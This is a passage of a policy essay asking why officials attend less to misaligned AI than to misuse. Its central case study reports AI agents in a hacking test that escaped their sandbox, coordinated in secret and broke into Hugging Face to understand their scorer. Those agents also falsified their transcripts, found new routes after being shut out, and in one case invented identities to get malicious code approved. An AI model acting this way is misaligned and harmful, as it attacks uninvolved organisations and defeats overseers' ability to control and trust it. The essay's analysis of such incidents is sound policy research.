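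The duties also tended to follow the existing remits of older institutions. Four in five of the bodies surveyed had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. They already supervised banks, online platforms or public purchasers, and the new duties mostly fell on organisations like these rather than on the companies that build the models. Such duties don't reach those companies whether a malicious person uses the model or the model itself is misaligned, so only part of this gap depends on the culprit.

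### Money, staff and the renamed British institute

Budgets would be the best evidence of priorities, but governments seldom divide them by culprit. Sunak said in October 2023 that Britain had put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety, and he announced an AI Safety Institute that would study everything from biased or misleading AI to "the most extreme risks of all". The money was therefore meant for misuse, loss of control and much else.

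In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The announcement emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it created a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office. Kyle spoke of protecting citizens from people who would use AI against their institutions and way of life. At first sight, this seems a clear case of officials choosing the human villain.

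But in his Munich speech that same month, Kyle also named the models themselves as a source of risk, so anyone who coded the announcement alone would record only the malicious user. The official reason for the new name was to "reflect its focus on serious AI risks with security implications", according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026, a phrase that could easily include a system that escapes control. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, apart from leaving aside bias and freedom of speech, subjects that concern neither villain.

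The institute's later work suggests that loss of control remained one of its concerns. The House of Lords Library describes two teams working on it. The control team designs and tests ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control, for example by having people audit behaviour that an AI monitor has flagged as suspicious. The alignment team funds research on making systems follow human intentions, preferably with methods that need little human supervision and so still work when there are too many systems for people to watch. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, an international research fund of about £15 million to which companies and other governments' institutes also contributed. The same month, RAND Europe published a study that the British government had commissioned on how to prepare for loss-of-control emergencies.

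The £15 million shows that the renamed institute took alignment seriously enough to raise money for it, but not whether alignment received more or less than misuse. Comparing the two would require each team's budget, including that of the new criminal misuse team, and a rule for dividing the cost of tests that serve both purposes. For instance, a test of whether an agent can break into a network is useful both to officials worried about terrorists and to those worried about the agent itself.

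Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. By January 2026 the government had published no bill, and Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle, had told a Commons committee that she preferred action in specific areas to a "big all-encompassing bill". California had therefore given loss of control more attention in law, through its reporting duty, while Britain had assigned more staff to research it.

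## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an intrusion no human ordered

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers store and share AI models, datasets and code. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not know whose agents they were. Five days later OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own and had been taking a test at the time.

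The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent receives a practice target with a specified weakness and must use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran the test without the safeguards it applies to its public products. It put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access, where it could install software only through an internal package store. Humans had ordered hacking, but only of the practice targets.

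Many agents had little chance of solving their tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Some tasks were broken because nobody could get into the target through the specified weakness. The agents rarely gave up, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another during the incident were among the 198 unsolved ones.

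OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed how they came to cooperate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. An agent that was stuck found it could leave messages in the package store, and within a few hours more than 50 others had joined in. In all, about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One agent gave the others hundreds of assignments.

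The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents used login details left exposed on the internet and previously unknown flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, they accessed Hugging Face's production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Who did it

Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it seems to have assumed that somebody was directing them. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the attacker might have used a "jailbroken" commercial model, meaning one whose safeguards somebody had got around, or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. Both guesses suggest a person who wanted the safeguards out of the way. In a sense there was such a person, an OpenAI employee who was running a test.

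OpenAI found out partly by luck that it was responsible for the intrusion. After leaving Hugging Face, the agents had turned to OpenAI's internal networks, where a security alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among what the agents had taken and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made the connection when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. In the nine days since the intrusion began, the evidence had also fitted a criminal gang or a hostile state. RAND's players faced the same doubt in their simulated attack until a briefer removed it.

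The developer contacted Hugging Face to have stolen passwords cancelled, which a terrorist group would not have done. Because the developer of a misaligned agent may have good reasons to help, attribution is easier than with a human attacker, provided the developer notices what its agents have done and admits it. CNAS (2026) warned that laboratories might not report every incident they find, and quoted an OpenAI employee who told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

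### Why they did it

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken in to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents' main aim was to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work, rather than to steal the answers.

By their account, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without attacking the target within hours of setting up the message board. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check the record of each attempt to see whether the agent had used the specified weakness. An agent with a broken task could never honestly pass such a check. The agents therefore looked for ways to fake a proper solution or erase the evidence of cheating, and went to Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked.

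The agents broke into another company because of a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make. They could have handed in their flags days earlier and passed.

In its August account OpenAI still calls looking up solutions "a primary driver", but it also describes the worry about the scorer. The difference in emphasis matters for preventing a repeat. If the agents were looking for answers, keeping answers off the internet might be enough. If they were trying to satisfy a scorer they had misunderstood, repairing the broken tasks and letting an agent report that a task is impossible would probably help more.

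Nobody has found malice in the attack. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped analyze it, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But some of the agents noticed they were going too far. In one of the reasoning extracts OpenAI published, an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" before adding "Yet goal solution". Another agent reasoned that its task did not cover real infrastructure, and paused. A third then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. By Shah and colleagues' definitions, this looks like misalignment rather than a mistake, because these agents had the information that should have stopped them.

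The evidence about motive is unusually good, but it has gaps. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' reasoning as they worked, which is better evidence than an explanation produced afterwards. But the transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also been practising how to falsify these records. About 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated contained successful falsifications, all small. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they flag in the text.

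### Other agents that exceeded their instructions

AI agents also took unapproved actions on the live internet during a hacking challenge run by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to MINT Lab's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026). The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and agents took such actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, took the other two.

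In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone, invented identities to persuade a volunteer to approve the code. The news site Forkast reports that some of the messages were in Danish.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but that figure comes from one challenge in which the models were already trying to hack something, so it is weak evidence about an agent that is booking flights or cooling a data centre. The Hugging Face case is limited in the same way, because only a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched ever joined the message board. But the cases come from several organisations. By September, Anthropic and Meta had both reported breaches by their own agents, according to Reuters in CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*.

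### The agents as the villain

Some politicians named the agents at once. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would give the government power to order a shutdown and require AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). Two days is very little time to write a bill, so Lieu and Moran may have already had the idea and used the incident as an occasion to introduce it.

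An opinion piece on Lieu's website, *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), said that the models "went rogue" and "roamed the internet unchecked for four days", and that the same acts would be a felony if a human had committed them. The comparison makes the agents sound like criminals, but it is legally difficult because criminal law usually depends on what a person knew or intended.

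On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) page lists witnesses from METR, Apollo Research, Georgetown's law school and the security company Dragos. The title uses the language of counterterrorism but names AI agents as the attackers. The subcommittee is responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, so it was an unlikely place to discuss an attack on a software company. Its chairman, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, had been interested in loss of control since at least 2025, which probably explains the venue better than any view about whether such incidents are attacks or accidents.

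The testimony dealt directly with misaligned AI. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, warned that misaligned agents could hide their goals to avoid being shut down and become "competent schemers". He asked Congress to require companies to give independent researchers the same access to models in development that employees have. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest and now runs the AI Futures Project, expected later swarms to be "hundreds of times" larger and warned that "the stakes of misalignment and loss of control will rise" as the technology improves.

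Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents now do so much so quickly that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). He wanted companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work.

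### The company as the villain

Other people blamed OpenAI. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wrote to Congress on 29 July that the incident "arose from decisions OpenAI made". OpenAI had chosen the test, switched off the safeguards and built the sandbox.

OpenAI's technical report later strengthened this case. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were communicating through the package store. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The leaders who handled a larger breach in early July did not realize that the agents had been cooperating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings.

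Hawley made the same complaint when he opened an inquiry in September. In a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, he called the company's handling of the test "reckless" and objected that it had "redacted many important details" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). He asked the company 16 questions and gave it until 1 October to answer. Hawley said at the hearing that Altman had declined an invitation to attend (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).

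Hawley called the agents rogue and also blamed the company. "If you break it, you pay for it," he told the hearing. He complained that AI executives admit their product is out of control and then say, in his words, "But we're not responsible for it."

Congress has long dealt with the makers of dangerous products, so a negligent company is a familiar culprit. But a court would have to decide what the company did wrong, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, testified that agents were exposing "gaps in the legal frameworks we have developed to protect people and infrastructure". For serious injuries and deaths, he proposed strict liability, under which a developer has to pay even if nobody can prove it was careless. He also suggested changing the main federal hacking law so that people could sue the developer when an agent carries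 out a cyberattack.

Strict liability would avoid the argument about motive. It would work less well for a catastrophe, because the damage might exceed what a company could pay. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, is instead seeking a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. It filed the lawsuit in California on 29 September. Liu reports that OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

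If the company is at fault because it designed the test and set its limits, a government can be at fault for the same reason. Agents supervised by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also took actions that nobody had approved.

### Back to China and criminals

Discussion of the incident also turned to human enemies. Liu reports that senators at the hearing disagreed over whether slowing AI development would give China the lead. Kokotajlo suggested that American companies could put less effort into using AI to improve AI, and that this would also slow China's progress.

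OpenAI itself drew lessons about human attackers, including that "threat actors may adopt autonomous offensive agent collectives". It expects many other models, including ones that anyone can download, to match its agents' abilities soon. This is a reasonable inference, because if 700 agents can break into a well-defended company by accident, a gang that copies the method can do it deliberately. In Singer's terms, the attack was evidence of greater capability, and officials already had people in mind who might have the intent.

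The two lessons call for different measures, though. Hugging Face can fix its software and watch its systems more closely, which will help against both criminals and agents that attack without human orders. Keeping the best models away from China or from criminals would not have prevented this attack, because the agents were already inside the company that built them.

### Whether software can go rogue

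Critics can fairly object to the word "rogue", which suggests a loyal servant who has turned against an employer. The agents pursued the goal OpenAI gave them, which was to pass a hacking test. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model, it found that the agents had probed hidden files and system settings more and more often as training went on, and that the training had reinforced this behavior. On this view, the agents did what people had unintentionally taught them to do. Calling them rogue attributes a humanlike decision to software and draws attention away from the people who trained it.

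The agents were adversaries in the security sense of the word, whatever they did or did not feel, because unlike an ordinary software fault, they found new routes after engineers tried to shut them out. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the package store, OpenAI treated the problem as an ordinary security fault. Staff took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and began closing the routes they had used. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to exchange messages and a new way onto the internet.

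Even so, the reply does not clear the company. OpenAI says that the model's agents had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available, so they may have learned the habit then. Hawley's position seems more sensible. The agents evaded their controls, which is a reason to change how companies train and monitor them, and OpenAI had failed to act on the warnings, which is a reason to hold it responsible. Calling the agents "rogue" without mentioning OpenAI's failure misleads people.

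### Whether a real case made the warning believable

The day after OpenAI's admission, Fortune (2026) wrote that many people had for years dismissed warnings of such incidents as hypothetical or alarmist. Some specialists had told the magazine that policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", an accident as alarming as the one at the American nuclear plant in 1979.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers a little evidence on this. Engagious, which tests political messages, held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they react to a message as they hear it.

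The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack, and it reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

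The attack also prompted these audiences to bring up the films *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot* and *Maximum Overdrive*, in which trucks and other machines attack people. Engagious had changed the script to acknowledge that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, which may have put the films in their minds. The audiences still took the danger seriously, although one version of the villain explanation predicts that thinking of science fiction would stop them from doing so.

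The comparison is weak evidence of the attack's own effect. Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds, for example replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. It gives no scores or sample sizes. Its list of future dangers included both people using AI to cause catastrophe and AI acting by itself, so nobody can tell which villain became more believable.

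In July, participants had already supported all six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The attack may therefore have changed how they saw the danger more than what they wanted done about it.

### What governments did

In Washington, the incident produced bills, an inquiry and a hearing within ten weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Binding effect on AI companies |
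|---|---|---|
| 23 July | The White House says it is monitoring the incident | None |
| 23 July | Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Only if it becomes law |
| Late July | Six House members propose independent security audits of the most powerful models | Only if it becomes law |
| 9 September | Hawley begins an inquiry into OpenAI | A demand for documents and answers |
| Late September | Several AI companies sign a White House commitment on testing | None, as it is voluntary |
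| 30 September | The Senate subcommittee holds its "Rogue AI" hearing | None |
| 1 October | Reports appear of Hawley and Murphy's planned liability bill | Only if it becomes law |

The audit bill would create a Commerce Department post to oversee AI security, and the department would accredit the auditors, according to a Reuters report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. The liability bill, which Hawley planned with the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy, would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents carry out hacking attacks. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, also cited the Hugging Face attack in support of their proposal to ban superintelligence and pause "advanced" AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*.

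These proposals would give officials definitions and duties that they lacked in July. The White House instead relied on its Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which companies signed in the week of the hearing. The commitment is "morally binding" but not legally enforceable, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, objected that a company could stop being morally bound. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's wish for compulsory rules put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. This disagreement was about regulating companies, and a senator could take either side whether he feared the agents or the Chinese.

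OpenAI acted before any legislature did. It locked away the research model behind most of the attack, delayed some of its training runs and promised tighter sandboxes and closer monitoring of its agents' reasoning. But it could decide for itself when to relax those measures, the same objection Blumenthal raised to the White House commitment. The hearing on 30 September ended without agreement on what Congress should do next.

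## Whether the lack of a human enemy explains the attention gap

American federal documents mentioned AI used for attacks and weapons three or four times as often as they mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. According to the villain explanation, AI pursuing its own goals received less attention because it has no human enemy behind it. This explanation holds only if officials judge new threats by models built around human enemies, misuse fits those models, misalignment fits them poorly, and that poor fit reduced the attention misalignment received.

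There is fair support for the idea that officials start from an enemy and that misuse suits this approach. Advice to policymakers tends to begin with who might act, and a bioterrorism plot gives police, intelligence services and export controllers obvious things to do. It is less clear that misalignment fits the approach badly. Players in RAND's crisis exercise quickly treated rogue agents as an enemy, and the head of MI5 included autonomous AI in his annual speech on threats. Security officials can evidently think about a machine that no human controls, at least once someone has presented them with that scenario.

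The claim that officials neglected misaligned AI because it involved no human enemy is the hardest to test. Counting documents cannot settle it, since officials who neglected misaligned AI because nobody had yet seen a serious case would have left the same records.

### Whether people take deliberate harm more seriously

Psychologists have tested part of the claim. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, Ames and Fiske (2013) gave people stories that differed only in whether the same harm was intended. In one of the studies, described in Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, 80 people read about a chief executive whose poor investment cut the employees' pay. Those who read that the cut was deliberate saw the harm as worse than those who read that it was an accident.

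The effect also appeared when participants put a price on the damage, and it persisted when the researchers rewarded accurate answers. The reward gave people who merely wanted to show their disapproval a reason to stop exaggerating. The summary of *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* attributes the whole effect to "blame motivation", meaning that once the researchers accounted for how much participants wanted to blame somebody, intention made no further difference to their estimates.

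The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* quotes Ames and Fiske as saying that policymakers sometimes "over-allocate resources to harms that feel highly intentional", such as murder and terrorism, when the data support spending on causes like global warming and malnutrition. They suggested that this might be partly because a harm looks bigger when it is intentional. But they inferred this from experiments that did not measure how policymakers spend money.

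It is also hard to generalize from a pay cut to AI policy, because the participants judged harm that had already happened, while an official who reads a warning has to imagine harm that may never happen. If intention made a catastrophe look 50 percent worse, that alone would seem too little to produce a threefold gap in mentions. But attention need not rise in proportion to perceived harm, since a minister who has time for only one danger will give all of it to the one that looks slightly worse.

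It is also unclear how these experiments apply to a misaligned machine. The villain explanation works only if people treat the data-centre agent like a burst pipe. But anyone who thinks the agent closed the valves on purpose may want to blame it, and may then exaggerate the damage as they would for a terrorist. Someone who thinks machines have no purposes can still blame the company. After the Hugging Face attack, people blamed both the agents and OpenAI.

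### Terrorism and climate change

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared a danger that has a human enemy with one that has none. Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, asked why Americans supported significant steps against terrorism after September 11 but were relatively indifferent to climate change. He argued that people weigh costs and benefits by intuition, and that four things sway their judgement:

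- The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.
- Probability neglect means concentrating on how bad an outcome would be and ignoring how unlikely it is.
- Outrage is anger at whoever did the harm.
- Myopia is a tendency to give too little weight to the future.

Of outrage, availability and myopia, only outrage clearly requires a culprit. Availability would have drawn attention to misuse because an official in 2024 could remember real terrorist attacks, while the examples of rogue AI that came most easily to mind were from films. Myopia would have had the same effect, because specialists often described loss of control as a problem for later. An official with no feelings about villains could therefore have worried more about terrorists than about misaligned AI.

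Probability neglect could even have increased official attention to misaligned AI. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2003) explains that people neglect probability when strong emotions are involved, and that fear of terrorism can therefore greatly exceed the likely harm. Human extinction is worse than any terrorist attack, so an official who ignored probabilities should have been preoccupied with it. The best reply is that misaligned AI aroused too little emotion for officials to neglect its probability. That may be right, but the weak emotional response would still need explaining, and the lack of a human enemy is only one possible reason for it.

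Sunstein thought that Americans would support significant steps on climate change if the steps came to seem cheap enough, or if new information, perhaps from a striking incident, showed that Americans had much to gain fairly soon. Neither condition requires an enemy. If the same is true of AI, the Hugging Face attack should have increased attention to loss of control even though no human had ordered it. Two members of Congress introduced a bill two days after OpenAI's admission.

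### How far these findings apply to officials

A study of lawyers suggests that professional training does not always correct the tendency to see deliberate harms as greater than equivalent accidental ones. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* compared judges, attorneys and people without legal training, who read about someone causing harm by accident or on purpose and rated how harmful the action was from 1 to 9. The accidents and the deliberate acts covered an equivalent range of harms, but all three groups rated the deliberate acts as more harmful. The effect was large (η² = 0.51, on a scale from 0 to 1).

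Judges and attorneys rated accidental harms lower than lay people did, but rated intentional harms about the same. Their training seems to have made them discount accidents more. If security officials are similar, they may treat loss of control to a misaligned agent as an accident and therefore underrate it.

Security officials may differ from judges and attorneys, who think about intent every day because it often decides whether a defendant is guilty and how long the sentence is. An emergency planner who deals with floods has no such habit, and an intelligence analyst who estimates enemy capabilities may have a different one. Officials also seldom decide alone. A committee may cancel out its members' biases, or someone may have written those biases into the agency's legal duties long ago.

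Findings about ordinary people probably apply better to elected politicians, who have to care what voters think even if they don't share their instincts. But this only matters for subjects that voters rank highly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, in which the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. It also notes that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on issues the public cares little about.

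Researchers could test this directly by giving officials the same account of the waterworks emergency, with the same casualties and damage costs, and changing only the cause. A quarter of the officials would read that terrorists closed the valves, a quarter that the data-centre agent did, a quarter that a careless company engineer did, and a quarter that an old pipe burst. Each official would then estimate the harm and divide a fixed budget between this danger and several others. The researchers would need about 64 officials in each group, or 256 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference (half a standard deviation) between any two groups. For a small difference (a fifth of a standard deviation), they would need nearly 400 in each. Recruiting that many would be difficult, since RAND got 17 current or former officials into four runs of its exercise.

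### What 1,063 Americans found most persuasive

Trippenbach and colleagues also ran a message test that might look like evidence about villains. They want to mobilise the public behind rules for AI, so they examined which warnings would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

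Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four of the messages each time. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in all. Forcing people to choose prevents them from calling everything important, but it measures only relative appeal, so a message could finish last and still persuade many of the people who read it.

Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most demographic groups.

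This comparison is between extinction and everyday harms, so it reveals little about misuse and misalignment. The existential risk theme covers more than rogue machines, because people could also cause extinction with AI's help. The weapons theme is closer to misuse, and a supporter of the villain explanation could cite the fact that it beat existential risk. But weapons of mass destruction are also more familiar than human extinction, and they can be frightening without killing everyone. The two most successful themes do not need a malicious enemy. A worker whose employer replaces her with software may resent the employer, but the employer is not the kind of enemy that counterterrorism officers pursue.

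Trippenbach and colleagues argue that existential risk draws a weak public response because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth builds up, and struggle to engage with dangers they cannot connect to their own lives. They do not attribute the weak response to the lack of a human enemy, and all three obstacles would apply equally to extinction by a terrorist's engineered virus. A third of the lawmakers whom ControlAI briefed endorsed a warning of extinction, so a warning that fails to rouse the public in a single sentence may still persuade a politician in a 45-minute meeting.

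Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could shift the theme's average. Mental health would have had a neutral score without one message that did very badly, in which somebody describes AI as a good therapist that made them doubt what was real.

### Whether experts ranked the dangers differently

If experts also thought misuse much more dangerous than misalignment, officials could reach the same view without a bias toward human villains. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* allows a rough comparison. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

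For each AI risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how harmful they thought it might be over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They did this twice, first assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards, then assuming that both would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. All 272 experts also picked up to three risks that concerned them most.

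| | AI used for weapons and cyberattacks | AI pursuing its own goals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new safeguards | 21% | About 17% | 1.2 |
| Chance with pragmatic safeguards | 12% | 9% | 1.3 |
| Experts who put it among their top three concerns | 26.8% | At most 21.6% | At least 1.2 |

The experts ranked misuse above misalignment, but the margin was much smaller than in official documents. If the mentions of the two dangers in federal documents had been split in the ratio of the experts' probabilities, AI pursuing its own goals would have had between 67 and 89 mentions, depending on which count for misuse is right, instead of 38. On this evidence, the experts' probabilities explain part of the gap but leave much of it unexplained.

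That result calls for caution because the experts rated the odds only for risks they knew about, so the two probabilities came from different, though overlapping, groups. Of the 272 experts, 125 claimed expertise in AI pursuing its own goals and 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, and people who study a danger may fear it more than others do. The choice of top concerns avoids this problem because every expert could choose from the whole list. Misalignment was not among the five most common choices, so its share could have been well below 21.6%, which would make the ratio higher.

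People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry about it more than their colleagues do, and experts tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than people with a good record in forecasting. If the experts overestimated both dangers by the same factor, the ratio between the two estimates would stay the same. But there is more reason to doubt the misalignment estimate, because there are no past catastrophes to base it on and the experts disagreed about it more.

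Officials wrote the documents between January 2020 and January 2026, mostly before the survey, so an official in 2021 could hardly have followed a consensus from late 2025. Officials also have good reasons to depart from a ranking by probability. If one of two equally likely dangers is much easier to prevent, a sensible government may spend most of its effort on that one. The survey did not ask which safeguards would work, but the experts expected pragmatic efforts to cut the odds of catastrophe by a little under half for each danger, which is some evidence that they did not think misalignment was hopeless.

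Experts as well as officials raised objections about machine minds. Some argued that AI has no goals of its own, so any harm must come from human values in the model. Another expert complained that this argument relied on "the most inflexibly anthropomorphic interpretation" of agency. The expert gave the example of a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while working through its own checklist, and asked readers to imagine the same thing happening to airline passenger records.

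The survey cannot show whether officials would have ranked the dangers differently. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that the panel included national policymakers and staff from the British and Korean AI safety institutes, but only 12 members gave a government as their employer.

### Other explanations for the gap

The villain explanation has at least six rivals. They overlap, and more than one may be true, but they predict different things.

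| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Misalignment has no human enemy | Attention stays low as evidence grows, or officials look for a human to blame |
| The evidence for misalignment was weaker | Attention rises as test results and incidents accumulate |
| Misalignment seemed less likely, or further away | Officials give the two dangers about the same relative weight as experts do |
| Officials had fewer tools for it | Officials mention misalignment but propose little |
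| Agencies for weapons already existed | Old agencies concentrate on misuse, and new ones cover both dangers |
| Industry and geopolitics discouraged it | Officials avoid burdening domestic developers and are more suspicious of foreign AI |
| Advocates chose to lead with misuse | Officials take up misalignment when somebody presents it to them first |

The idea that weak evidence caused the attention gap fits the events of summer 2026 well. Congress acted within weeks of OpenAI's admission, although no human enemy had appeared. Focus groups that heard about the attack found AI dangers in general more plausible.

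Evidence explains official attention less well in the earlier years. The Bletchley Declaration and President Biden's executive order both named the problem of control in late 2023, when researchers had little evidence of it. Three prominent documents from Washington then left it out between April 2024 and June 2025, while researchers were publishing more tests of deceptive and autonomous behaviour. If officials had simply followed the evidence, one would expect their attention to have grown. The lack of a human enemy cannot explain the decline either, since a rogue AI lacked one in both 2023 and 2025. Three documents are only weak evidence of a decline, though.

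Timing justifies the officials' priorities better than probability alone does. A minister who agreed with Bengio and colleagues that loss of control was not yet an immediate risk could reasonably have dealt with cyberattacks first and left misaligned AI for her successor.

Lack of tools seems to have been a smaller obstacle. The shortage of detailed measures in documents on AI pursuing its own goals fits this explanation, but it was too small to prove much. Members of Congress proposed measures soon after the Hugging Face attack. Some, like liability for damage and penalties for hacking, came from existing areas of law and could have been adapted earlier. None of the proposals had become law by early October 2026, so it is too soon to say whether they would work.

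Officials may neglect misaligned AI because it lacks a human villain or because their agencies were set up to deal with other threats, and the two explanations are hard to separate. Counterterrorism and nonproliferation agencies exist because earlier governments feared human enemies, so an official in one of them may believe misaligned AI is a threat and still neglect it because it isn't her job. Britain's AI Security Institute fits the second explanation. It was a new body with no older mission to protect, and it set up teams on both criminal misuse and control. Giving officials a new remit should help a great deal if the problem is mainly one of job descriptions, but it will help less if they find a machine enemy hard to take seriously, because they will neglect that part of the remit.

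Industry had reasons to prefer the misuse story. A government can reduce misuse partly by acting against people outside the AI companies, such as chip smugglers and buyers of dangerous biological materials. To reduce misalignment, it mostly has to act on the developers, who made the faulty system. Trippenbach and colleagues point to the power of technology lobbyists and to new campaign funds to elect American legislators who oppose AI regulation. Such pressure would suppress rules on both dangers, but it should suppress rules on misalignment more. On this account, the lack of a human enemy matters because it leaves the government with nobody to regulate except a powerful domestic industry.

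Geopolitics may explain why Howard Lutnick, in his June 2025 statement, asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to look for covert misbehaviour only in foreign AI. A supporter of the villain explanation might reply that a foreign back door has a human enemy behind it. Both readings fit the statement. The White House later responded to the Hugging Face attack with a voluntary commitment for companies. That response fits the explanation based on industry and geopolitics better, because by then the danger from American agents was no longer hypothetical.

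### Whether advocates taught officials to worry about misuse

Officials may also have heard more about misuse because the people who warned them chose to focus on it. When Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023, he sorted the dangers of AI by when they might arrive. He gave most of his attention to the medium term, two to three years away, when AI might help many more people to misuse biology, and said he did so because those dangers were both close and severe. He placed the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems in the long term, and mentioned that such systems might eventually threaten humanity as a whole.

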